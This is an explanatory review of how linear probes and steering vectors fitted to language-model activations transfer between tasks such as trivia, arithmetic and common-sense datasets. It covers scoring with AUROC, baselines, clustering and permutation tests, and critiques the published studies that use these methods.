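# Mapping a language model's skills by moving internal classifiers between tasks

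## Skills, internal classifiers and transfer: the background

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a neural network's input or output from the numbers the network computes along the way. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, a study of image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers because probes take readings at many points in a network without changing it. Researchers now fit probes to large language models, the networks behind chatbots, and some researchers test whether a probe fitted on one task still works on another. Repeating this test for every pair of tasks produces a table of scores, and the pattern in the table may be evidence of how a model organises its abilities.

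Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, fitted probes on trivia questions to predict whether a model's answer would be right before it began writing. The probes also worked on questions about cities and birth years and, more weakly, Olympic medals, but were close to chance on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems. They did well on sums like "What is 5 plus 2?", so a simple split between facts and mathematics doesn't explain the failure on GSM8K. The model may recall the answer to a short sum as it would a fact. Or the probes may detect how familiar a question is, which matters little in a problem with several steps. Both explanations fit the results, but they imply different things about what is inside the model.

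### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, units called neurons transform the result, and the layer adds what it has computed to each token's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

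An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) probed Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, at the last of its 28 layers. Each activation in this model has 3,584 numbers, so a text of a hundred tokens produces about ten million numbers across all the layers. Most work on probes assumes that a property such as "this answer is right" corresponds to a direction in the 3,584-dimensional space, and that no single number needs to mean anything by itself.

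### Linear probes and how to score them

A linear probe gives each activation h a score:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h is the sum of each number in h times its weight, and b shifts that sum up or down. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it.

The usual way to find w and b is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and picks the w and b that make the known labels as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. The language model stays frozen. Overfitting is a serious risk with this many weights, because a probe on 3,584-number activations can separate almost any 3,585 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only the probe's performance on examples kept out of the fitting is therefore meaningful. Moreno Cencerrado and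 colleagues used a simpler method with no fitting. They averaged the activations for questions the model got right, subtracted the average for questions it got wrong, and used the difference as w.

What a probe measures depends on its labels. A correctness probe predicts whether the model's own answer is or will be right, so its labels come from checking the model's answers against an answer key. A truth probe predicts whether a given statement is true, whoever wrote it, and needs only a list of statements labeled true or false.

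The standard score for a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three wrong ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs of one right and one wrong answer (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ordering gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones.

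AUROC doesn't depend on how common the positives are, which makes it safer than plain accuracy. In one experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), only 17% of one model's activations were positive on average. A classifier that always predicted "no" would have had an accuracy of 83% but an AUROC of 0.5. An overall shift in the scores doesn't change AUROC either, so a probe can rank a new task's answers well even when its old cut-off between "right" and "wrong" no longer works. The trivia probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reached AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86 on one-step sums, depending on the model, and 0.50 to 0.60 on the word problems.

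A probe's accuracy also depends on which token it reads. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that signs of a correct answer were clearest on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one small model on trivia, a probe on those tokens scored 0.85, against 0.71 for a probe on the last token the model wrote. Different findings about what transfers between tasks may therefore come from probing different tokens.

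Researchers compare the directions of two probes by their cosine similarity, (u·v)/(‖u‖‖v‖), where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), which lie 45 degrees apart, have a cosine of 0.71. In 3,584 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value like 0.3 is low but still much higher than chance would produce. Azizian and colleagues treat anything under 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, which is a loose threshold for the orthogonality their title claims.

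They also found that probes with more similar directions did better on each other's tasks, with a correlation of 0.59, and attributed the failures to this geometry. A correlation alone can't establish the cause, and this one leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. Cosines between probes are also noisy. When Mehrafarin and Konstas refitted each probe five times on overlapping parts of the same task's data, the least similar pair typically had a cosine of only 0.82 to 0.84.

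### Reading information and changing behaviour

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They commonly compute it as a difference of class means, by averaging the activations from examples with the behaviour, averaging those from examples without it, and subtracting the second average from the first.

v = (mean with the behaviour) − (mean without it)

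While the model runs, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector v comes from the same subtraction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used to build a probe. A single vector can therefore be used to read a model's internal state or to change its behavior, but doing the first well does not guarantee that it will do the second.

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, tested both on the same behaviour. Their models wrote a heading before each step, such as "Reasoning" or "Code". They computed a difference of means by subtracting the average activation at code headings from the average at reasoning headings. Adding this vector cut one model's tool calls per maths problem from 3.90 to 0.56. In Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model they tried, a linear probe told the two kinds of heading apart perfectly,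 with an AUROC of 1.000. But steering along the probe's direction left 1.235 tool calls per problem, while steering with the difference of means left 0.235.

A toy case shows how the best direction for reading can differ from the difference of means. Suppose the first number in an activation is a signal plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The ideal probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are (1, −1). The class means differ only in the first number, so their difference points along (1, 0). The cosine between these two directions is 0.71. In two real models, Mehrafarin and Konstas found much lower median cosines, 0.30 and 0.23, between their probes' weights and what was in effect the difference of means.

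Sometimes a readable direction has no detectable influence on the related behaviour. People take different risks depending on whether an earlier gain or loss is still on paper or already settled. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) built a difference-of-means direction for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, from 756 matched pairs of prompts. The direction separated the two cases on new prompts, but when they pushed the model along it, forwards or backwards, the median change in its bets was zero at every strength they tried.

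In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction for output language reliably switched the language models wrote in, across several model families. The direction is therefore part of how these models represent language, but probably not all of it, because removing it did not fully erase their language identity.

Mehrafarin and Konstas ran an experiment closer to the question of skills. They copied activations from a run in which the model reasoned step by step into a run in which it answered at once, and labelled each activation by whether copying it made the answer correct. Probes predicted this label well across 25 tasks, with a mean AUROC of 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B. They then built a direction for each question from the mean activation for each label. Turning the model's activation towards a question's own direction raised accuracy from 46% to 85%, but turning it towards the average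 direction for the whole task left accuracy at 46%. The 85% needs some caution, because the labels depend on the known answer and a question's own direction may partly encode it. The result for the average direction is more informative, because it shows that even when one probe could predict the labels across a task's questions, their average direction did not help the model solve them.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, describes the general problem as whether the model uses the information that the probe found. A probe cannot settle this, because researchers fit it after the fact and it plays no part in the model's computation. In Alain and Bengio's paper, for example, probe error in an untrained digit-recognition network fell from 8% to 2% after the image passed through the network's random layers. The information was easy to read even though the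 network had not learned to use it.

### Three meanings of "skill"

People use the word "skill" to mean a label, a statistical factor or a mechanism, and they often switch between these meanings when arguing about transfer.

A label is a human judgement about what a task requires. Mehrafarin and Konstas sort their 25 tasks into six types of reasoning. They classify a set of questions about a table of penguins as logic because the answers follow by deduction, but someone else might have classified it as table reading. Belinkov notes that a dataset is also an imperfect stand-in for a task. For example, GSM8K is treated as a test of mathematics, but a model that misreads the English will also fail it.

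Factor analysis uses scores from many models on many benchmarks to infer unobserved variables, called factors, that can explain correlations between the scores. If models that do well on law also tend to do well on medicine, for example, one factor may explain the correlation. In the extreme case, a single general factor explains the correlations among nearly all the benchmarks. Because factors describe differences among models, they can't be inferred from the scores of a single model, which have no correlations across models.

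A mechanism is a set of neurons, attention heads or directions inside one model that several tasks depend on, so disabling it harms performance on all of them. Another model with the same scores on those tasks might work differently.

Factor analysis can find a common factor behind two tasks that share no mechanism, and it can miss a mechanism that tasks do share. Bigger models tend to be better at both French and chess, so the two scores would rise together even if no part of any model served both. Every model may also use the same machinery to parse a question, but if all of them do it equally well, that machinery produces no differences in scores for factor analysis to find.

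### The hypothesis

The claim to test is that if probes transfer between two tasks, the tasks rely on a shared internal mechanism. Orgad and colleagues come close to stating this. Across ten datasets, they found that correctness probes transferred meaningfully only between tasks that seem to need similar skills, such as recalling facts. Starting from these human labels for skills, they concluded that information about truthfulness is "skill-specific" and that models have a separate mechanism for each kind.

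Other researchers make the same inference from successful transfer. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes for properties such as the expertise of the intended audience. The probes were fitted on maths and exam-style prompts and also worked on factual questions, so the researchers inferred a "task-general internal variable". But they had applied the same framing templates to the new questions, so a probe that had learned only the templates' wording would have transferred just as well.

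Failed transfer is also hard to interpret. In *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), the performance of probes dropped on new datasets, and dropped most when the type of task changed. But the task types were question answering, verification and multiple choice, which differ more in format than in skill.

For the hypothesis to hold, the model must use the direction that a probe finds, and that direction must be part of the computation that solves the task. Correctness probes may not meet the second condition. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues noticed that when a model replied "I don't know", its activation lay at the far negative end of their correctness direction, and they suggest that the direction may track confidence. Two tasks could share a confidence signal even if the model computes their answers in entirely different ways.

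If the hypothesis is right, transfer between probes should line up with other signs of shared machinery, and four kinds of evidence bear on that:

- Activations supply the transfer matrix, a table whose entry for row A and column B says how well a probe or steering vector from task A works on task B.
- Model parts permit a more direct test, called ablation, in which researchers remove or replace the activity of chosen neurons or attention heads and see which tasks suffer together.
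- Weights show whether further training on one task helps or harms another, and whether the changes from several tasks can coexist in one model.
- Scores on benchmarks, compared across many models, show which abilities rise and fall together.

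## How a transfer matrix is built and turned into a map

Researchers build a transfer matrix by choosing a set of tasks, fitting a probe on each one and testing every probe on every task. They turn the matrix into a map by adjusting the scores to make them comparable, then grouping tasks that transfer in similar ways. Choices at each stage, above all what the probe should predict, can change which tasks are grouped together.

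### Precedents in neuroscience and computer vision

Neuroscientists were already moving classifiers between conditions in 2008. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015), a review of such experiments, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell apples from bananas using the brain activity of people looking at them. If it also works when people touch the fruit, the brain area must represent the two objects similarly in both cases. A failure to transfer is harder to interpret. In one experiment in the review, activity in a brain region distinguished the gestures of rock, paper, scissors both when people made them and when they watched them, but classifiers did not transfer between making and watching. The region might have used separate groups of neurons for the two. A later study that selected its measurement points differently did find transfer between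 performing and watching actions in that region, so the earlier failure may have come from the method.

King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, described a full matrix of classifier scores, with a row for each moment of brain activity used for training and a column for each moment used for testing. A square block of high scores means the brain kept one code throughout, while a narrow diagonal means it went through a series of codes. Training and testing a new classifier at each moment could not reveal the difference, because it would succeed in both cases.

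In *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) mapped 26 vision tasks, such as estimating depth and finding edges. They trained a network on each task, froze the part that encodes the image, and trained a small readout network to solve each of the other tasks from that encoding. Tasks about 3D structure, 2D structure, simple geometry and meaning formed separate clusters. All 4 million images had labels for every task, so differences between the images could not explain differences in transfer. Researchers who study language models rarely have this advantage, because tasks such as answering trivia questions and doing sums use different texts.

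Antonello, Vo and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations*, adapted the method to 100 ways of representing English text, including the layers of several language models and labels for parts of speech. Like Zamir and colleagues, they fitted a new readout for every pair, so they measured whether one representation contains the information needed for another. A transfer matrix for probes is a stricter test, because the probe from task A has to work on task B unchanged. Refitting it on task B within a single language model would produce B's own probe.

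### Choosing the tasks

The choice of tasks limits which groups a map can show. The 25 tasks of Mehrafarin and Konstas include one logic puzzle in three sizes and one object-tracking puzzle in three sizes. Of the 92 transfers between tasks of the same reasoning type, 12 are between versions of the same puzzle, where classifiers would probably transfer well even if the reasoning types meant nothing. The three arithmetic tasks are the only ones with numeric answers, so a separate arithmetic cluster could reflect either the skill or the answer format. A better selection would test each skill in several formats and use each format for several skills.

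### Choosing the label

The choice of label determines what the map measures. With correctness labels, researchers have to decide what to do when the model refuses to answer. Orgad and colleagues left refusals out. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, which got 235 right, got 402 wrong and refused to answer 147. If refusals count as wrong answers, a probe can score well by detecting refusals, and two tasks may seem related only because the model declines questions in the same way on both. Detecting refusals was not the main reason the correctness probe did well on another small model, Llama 3.2 3B. When Kazei dropped refusals from the evaluation, the probe kept about 83% of its advantage over classifiers that saw only the question.

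Truth labels record whether a statement is true, which may not match what the model has learned. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for classifying it. A map made with truth labels therefore groups kinds of statement, and it may also fail to distinguish checking a sum from working one out.

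Mehrafarin and Konstas use a rescue label, which records whether copying an activation into a direct-answer run makes the answer correct. This label works even when the model gets too few direct answers right to train a correctness probe. On one set of 250 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved only one (0.4%) when answering directly, so a correctness probe would have had one positive example. The rescue probe for the same task reached an AUROC of 0.88.

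The rescue label is closer to the computation, because it records what the model does with an activation. But it has its own confound, because activations from early in the reasoning rescue the answer more often than later ones. A probe might just detect how far the reasoning has got. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and fitted control probes to them, which could learn only position. On other tasks the control probes had an average AUROC of 0.518 in Llama, so position explains little of the transfer.

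Even small changes to a label can matter. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) labels a question positive if any of six answers from the model is right. A question that the model usually gets wrong can therefore be positive, though an ordinary correctness label would probably make it negative.

Probes are most often trained to predict correctness, but a correctness probe detects a signal of success and can miss a mechanism that two tasks share. Suppose a model uses the same mechanism for plain sums and for the sums inside word problems. If it fails at plain sums because the numbers are long and at word problems because it misreads the text, the two probes will detect different signals and may not transfer at all, despite the shared mechanism. Strictly speaking, a map made from correctness probes therefore shows how success and failure appear in different tasks.

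### Choosing the token and layer

Changing the token a probe reads can break transfer even when the task stays the same. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) fitted probes on a true-or-false token added after trivia answers, then tested them on the last token of trivia texts without that token. The best probes still worked well in Gemma 2 2B but were close to chance in Llama 3.2 3B.

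The choice of layer matters just as much. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes truth probes fitted on plain statements and tested on text in chat format. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 but were at chance at layers 24 to 30, so a matrix built at layer 27 would have shown no link between the two settings.

Researchers can use one layer for the whole matrix, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did, or choose one for each task. Orgad and colleagues found the best token and layer for each test dataset and fitted the probes from all the other datasets there. This gives each column the best chance of high scores, but scores in different columns may then come from different parts of the model. In either case, researchers need to make the choice on data that they don't use for the final scores. Kazei points out that taking the best of 29 layers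 makes a probe look slightly better than its baseline even when there is nothing to find.

### Fitting and testing the probes

The researcher next fits one probe per task. Activations from the same answer resemble each other, so Mehrafarin and Konstas split each task's data by question and never tested a probe on a question used to fit it. Otherwise a probe could have scored well by recognising the question.

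They also standardised the activations, which means subtracting each number's average μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ. The score of the probe is then

w·((h − μ)/σ) + b = (w/σ)·h + constant

When the probe moves to a new task, replacing the old μ with the new task's average would shift every score by the same amount and leave the AUROC unchanged. Replacing σ would change the direction w/σ, so it would no longer be the same probe. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore kept both values from the original task.

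For n tasks, the matrix has n in-task scores on its diagonal and n(n − 1) transfer scores elsewhere, or 600 transfer scores for 25 tasks. Some transfer scores may be well below 0.5. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes fitted on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on another dataset, HaluEval, while probes fitted on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. Orgad and colleagues replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value because a reversed signal is still a signal. This would turn 0.18 into 0.82, making two tasks look closely related when a probe fitted on one is systematically wrong on the other. It would also turn a useless probe's 0.45 into 0.55, so scores from pure noise would average more than 0.5. It is safer to use the original values for a map.

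### Normalising and subtracting baselines

Raw transfer scores are hard to compare because some tasks are easier to predict than others, whatever the probe. A simple correction is to divide the transferred probe's advantage over guessing by the advantage of the target task's own probe:

normalised transfer = (transfer − 0.5)/(in-task score of the target − 0.5)

The result is 1 if the transferred probe does as well as the target task's own probe and 0 if it does no better than guessing. Kazei reports a similar ratio for accuracy. In Llama 3.2 3B, a correctness probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label when it was moved to another dataset, but transfer collapsed in the other two models.

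A probe may also transfer because it detects something that can be seen without looking inside the model. One example is the model's output probabilities, which tend to be higher for correct answers. Orgad and colleagues subtracted the AUROC of a score based on these probabilities from the probe's, which removed most of the apparent transfer. The probe may also be detecting the wording of the question. To test this, Kazei fitted four classifiers to the question text, giving some of them the topic and expected difficulty as well. On Qwen3-1.7B, the correctness probe beat the best of these classifiers by only 2.4 percentage points.

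An invented example shows how much these corrections can matter. Suppose correctness probes have in-task AUROCs of 0.85 for trivia, 0.82 for fact lookup, 0.92 for arithmetic and 0.88 for word problems. The trivia probe scores 0.76 on fact lookup, and the arithmetic probe scores 0.74 on word problems. Normalising gives 0.26/0.32 = 0.81 for the factual pair and 0.24/0.38 = 0.63 for the mathematical pair, so the factual tasks look more closely related.

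Now suppose that output probabilities alone score 0.75 on fact lookup and 0.60 on word problems. The trivia probe is only 0.01 better than this baseline, while the arithmetic probe is 0.14 better. Putting the baseline in place of 0.5 in the formula reverses the order of the two pairs:

| Invented example | Transfer | Target's own probe | Normalised | Output probabilities | Normalised above output probabilities |
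|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia to fact lookup | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Arithmetic to word problems | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The corrected figure for the factual pair is also much less certain. Its denominator is only 0.07, so an error of 0.02 in the transfer score would change the result by 0.29, compared with 0.07 for the mathematical pair.

If a model has a single confidence signal that affects its output probabilities on every task, the probes and the probabilities will both reflect it, so subtracting one from the other will hide something the tasks share. A difference of zero also doesn't prove that the probe is redundant, because the probe and the probabilities could be right about different questions. A more informative test would be to give a classifier both scores and see whether it does better than with the probabilities alone.

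Zamir and colleagues rejected linear rescaling for their vision tasks because output quality may improve at different rates as the error falls. Instead, for each target task, they compared every pair of sources and counted how often each gave the better result on the same test image. If source A wins on 75% of the images and B on 25%, A gets a ratio of 3 against B. They then used the main eigenvector of the table of ratios to give each source a single score. This method uses only the order of the results, but the scores for each target always add up to 1, so a target on which every source fails gets the same total as one on which every source succeeds. AUROC has the same scale for every task, so the simpler linear rescaling is easier to defend for probes.

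### Keeping or removing the asymmetry

Transfer from A to B can differ greatly from transfer from B to A. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) fitted probes on trivia and on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, to predict how the model would judge its own answer. The MNLI probe scored 0.934 on trivia, but the trivia probe scored 0.587 on MNLI. After normalising, these scores are 0.89 and 0.24, and their average, 0.56, is far from both.

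Noise is one possible cause of asymmetry. King and Dehaene note that a classifier fitted on clean data and tested on noisy data can do better than one fitted on noisy data and tested on clean data. This does not seem to explain the MNLI result, because the trivia probe scored higher on its own task (0.986 against 0.868 for MNLI) but transferred worse. The researchers suggest that the MNLI probe detects a general signal of evaluation and the trivia probe something more specific. Kaplan and colleagues recommend reporting both directions when there is no theoretical reason to prefer one, so that nobody can pick the better result.

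Most clustering methods need a single distance for each pair of tasks. The simplest approach is to average the transfer scores in the two directions. Another is to compare the tasks' whole rows, or profiles. Zamir and colleagues compared tasks by how well they transferred to others, while Antonello and colleagues compared representations by how well others transferred to them. Profiles preserve some of the asymmetry, but two tasks whose probes fail on every other task will have similar profiles even though nothing transfers between them.

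### Grouping the tasks

Hierarchical clustering starts with each task in its own group, merges the two closest groups, and repeats until only one is left. The merges form a tree, and cutting the tree at some height gives a set of groups.

In the invented example, suppose the distance between two tasks is 1 minus their normalised transfer, and transfer is the same in both directions. Suppose also that transfer between any factual task and any mathematical task is 0.20 before the baseline correction and 0.10 after it. Before the correction, trivia and fact lookup merge first, at a distance of 0.19, then arithmetic and word problems merge at 0.37, and the two pairs join at 0.80. After the correction, the mathematical tasks merge at 0.50, the factual tasks at 0.86 and the two pairs at 0.90. Cutting the tree into two groups gives "facts" and "mathematics" both times, even though after the correction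 the factual tasks are hardly closer to each other than to arithmetic.

A silhouette score shows this weakness. For each task it is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other tasks in its group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. It is close to 1 for a task that fits its group well and close to 0 for one on the border. After the correction, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.04 for trivia and from 0.54 to 0.44 for arithmetic.

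An embedding places the tasks as points in a space without forcing them into groups. Antonello and colleagues used multidimensional scaling, which arranges the points so that their distances match those in the data as closely as possible. In their map, the successive layers of language models such as GPT-2 formed a path from the meaning of the current word towards that of the next one. The first two dimensions explained 22% and 10% of the variation, much more than any other dimension. A two-dimensional plot still leaves out about two thirds of the variation, so points that look close may be far apart.

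### Testing whether the groups are real

The 600 transfer scores among 25 tasks are not independent, because each task is involved in 48 of them, 24 times as the source of the probe and 24 times as the target. If one task is unusually easy to predict, all 24 scores in its column go up, but an ordinary significance test would treat them as 24 separate pieces of evidence.

A permutation test solves this by shuffling whole tasks. The Mantel test is a permutation test for comparing two matrices that cover the same items. To test a proposed grouping, the researcher makes a second matrix with 0 for two tasks in the same group and 1 for two tasks in different groups, and then takes three steps:

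1. Calculate the correlation between this matrix and the matrix of transfer distances, leaving out the diagonal.
2. Shuffle the tasks in one matrix, moving each task's row and column together, and calculate the correlation again.
3. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a correlation at least as high as the real one.

Mehrafarin and Konstas applied the same logic to a difference in averages. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes had a mean AUROC of 0.71 on other tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 on tasks of different types. They shuffled the type labels among the 25 tasks 100,000 times, and no shuffle produced a difference as large. The difference is therefore very unlikely to be an accident of how they sorted the tasks. But the test cannot show why the difference exists, and any other property that divides the tasks in the same way, such as answer format, would also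 pass.

With too few tasks, the p-value cannot fall below 0.05. *Mantel Test*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook from UW Pressbooks, has an example with six items in two groups of three. The correlation is 0.94, but the p-value is 0.1 because there are only ten ways to split six items into two groups of three, and the real split is one of them. Four tasks in two pairs, as in the invented example, allow only three splits, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/3. With two equal groups, it takes at least eight tasks to get below 0.05.

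*Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association* (2023) warns of false positives when the data are autocorrelated, as when nearby places have similar climates. Near-copies of a task may also cause false positives, because shuffling treats three sizes of one puzzle as three unrelated tasks. Researchers could merge these versions before the test or keep them together in every shuffle.

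A grouping that passes may still depend on the particular probes, layers or tasks. Zamir and colleagues varied the amount of training data by a factor of 16 and the size of their networks by a factor of 4, and their map hardly changed. The map's ranking of source tasks also correlated at 0.86 and 0.82 with results on two outside image collections. Mehrafarin and Konstas repeated their analysis at three layers of Llama, and the advantage for tasks of the same type stayed between 0.05 and 0.06. But all three were among the last six of the model's 32 layers, so the result is only weak evidence about the earlier ones.

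A researcher can test how much the clusters depend on the choice of tasks by leaving some out at random, clustering the rest again, and counting how often each pair ends up together. Comparing clusters across models is a further check. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) groups 22 tasks by the activity of attention heads in nine models. Every model separated formal, structured tasks from the rest in the same way. But CommonsenseQA, a test of common sense, had seven different sets of partners across the nine models, so its place in any single model's map means very little.

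## What correctness classifiers show when moved between tasks

Four studies have tested correctness probes, or close variants, on enough tasks to map a model's skills. In all four, probes transferred to some tasks but not others. Their conclusions differ on how much the tasks have in common, partly because each study compared its transfer scores with a different standard.

### Ten datasets and the "skill-specific" reading

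Orgad and colleagues built their matrix in four small models: Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Three of their ten datasets test recall of facts: TriviaQA (a large trivia collection), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and Movies (who played a given character). Natural Questions and a second version of HotpotQA include a text that contains the answer. Winogrande and Winobias test whether the model can tell whom or what a pronoun refers to, and Orgad and colleagues count these two and MNLI as tests of common sense. The other two datasets contain maths problems and film reviews, respectively, and the model classifies the reviews as positive or negative.

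Most of the raw transfer scores were above 0.5, but this pattern is not evidence of a general signal of correctness. Orgad and colleagues flipped every AUROC below 0.5, so useless probes would have produced the same pattern.

The scoring rule of Orgad and colleagues can hide extreme reversals. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that, from layer 4 onwards, separated true from false almost perfectly on simple factual statements. On negated versions of the statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked false statements above true ones. The scoring rule would have counted this as nearly perfect transfer. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

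After Orgad and colleagues subtracted their baseline (the model's raw output score for the least likely token in its answer), little transfer remained. The exceptions were mainly among the three factual datasets and among the three common-sense datasets. The "skill-specific" reading is based on these exceptions.

The two groups don't rest on equally good evidence, because the baseline varies so much between datasets. These are the scores for the instruction-trained Mistral 7B:

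| Test dataset | Its own probe | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Movies | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Winobias | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Winogrande | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| MNLI | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Maths | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

On the factual datasets, a probe trained on another dataset must be nearly as good as the dataset's own probe to beat the baseline, so the transfer within the factual group is impressive. On the common-sense datasets, the baseline is close to guessing, so even modest transfer remains almost intact after subtracting it. On Winogrande, the scoring rule gives even a useless probe at least 0.5, which is above the baseline.

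The choice of baseline matters too. In the base version of Mistral 7B, the score of the least likely answer token had an AUROC of 0.49 on MNLI, while the average score over the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.93. The probe trained on MNLI, applied to the last answer token, reached 0.84. If the average had been the baseline, any probe tested on MNLI would have had little chance of beating it.

Orgad and colleagues also report a one-way link from TriviaQA to maths that they could not explain. Because of the scoring rule, this link might be reversed, with the trivia probe ranking wrong maths answers above right ones. The other three models showed broadly similar patterns, but they differed enough that Orgad and colleagues suggest the models may encode truthfulness differently.

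### Seven datasets and the directions of the probes

Azizian and colleagues used fewer datasets but looked more closely at the probes. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B on short factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), questions about a given passage (SQuAD), biology questions (BioASQ) and arithmetic word problems (GSM8K and the simpler SVAMP). Another language model judged whether each answer was right.

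Azizian and colleagues found that the probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked on each other's datasets, while biology and maths fell outside this group. The results were similar at two layers and two token positions. The factual group resembles the one in Orgad and colleagues' matrix, but TriviaQA is an odd member because Azizian and colleagues describe their version as a reading-comprehension dataset, in which the model has a text to consult. If the group reflected recall from memory, TriviaQA should have grouped with SQuAD instead. The three datasets may belong together because they contain similar general-knowledge questions, however the model answers them.

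The similarity of the probes' directions followed the same pattern. The TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes had a cosine above 0.7, while most pairs were below 0.5. Across all 42 pairs, cosine and transfer had a correlation of 0.59, with a reported p-value of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵. That is about the p-value that independent pairs would give, but these pairs come from only seven tasks, and each cosine counts twice because it is the same whichever way the probe is moved. The p-value therefore overstates the evidence for the correlation.

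Azizian and colleagues also fitted sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. These probes predicted correctness about as well as the ordinary ones, and their nonzero weights show which of the 3,584 numbers in an activation each probe uses. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30% of these numbers, but most pairs shared less than 15%. This low overlap is weaker evidence for separate signals than it seems, because two probes could read the same signal from different numbers. When several numbers carry the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the others, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps. Fitting sparse probes on two halves of the same dataset would show how much overlap to expect when the signal is certainly shared.

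A more demanding test asked whether several tasks together could make up for the failures of each one alone. For each target dataset, Azizian and colleagues fitted a probe on the other six, and it did substantially worse than the target's own probe. They then took the six separate probes θ₁ to θ₆ and looked for the best weighted sum of them:

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆

The combination still fell short, even though they chose its weights α using the target's own labels, which gave it a considerable advantage. A more flexible classifier, with 16 small networks and a gate that chose among them, did no better than the linear probe fitted on the same six datasets.

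The target's best direction therefore lies at least partly outside the space spanned by the other six. The seven tasks may still have something in common, because some of a probe's weights only cancel noise, so the best directions can differ between datasets even if the signal is the same. The other six directions can also do worse than the target's own probe and still do better than chance.

When Azizian and colleagues added up the seven separate probes, the sum did about as well as one probe fitted on all seven datasets, and only slightly worse than each dataset's own probe. This result rules out strong conflict between the tasks, but it fits both separate and shared signals. They take it as support for orthogonal directions, arguing that overlapping probes would interfere when added, but only probes that point in partly opposite directions interfere, and probes that point the same way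 reinforce each other.

They suggest that the classifiers fail because activations from different tasks form separate clusters, and right and wrong answers differ much less than the tasks do. Separate clusters can't be the whole explanation, because a simple shift between tasks would leave the AUROC unchanged. The direction that separates right from wrong answers, or the noise around it, must also differ between tasks.

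*The Confidence Manifold* presents fitting probes on several datasets together as the remedy for poor transfer. Its probes classify supplied answers, so they are closer to truth probes. When fitted on TruthfulQA alone, they scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on questions about science, common sense and fact-checking, although each of these datasets had a readable signal of its own. The disagreement with Azizian and colleagues about combining datasets may come from the choice of datasets, since a mixture can only help if it includes something close to the target.

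### Trivia, sums and word problems

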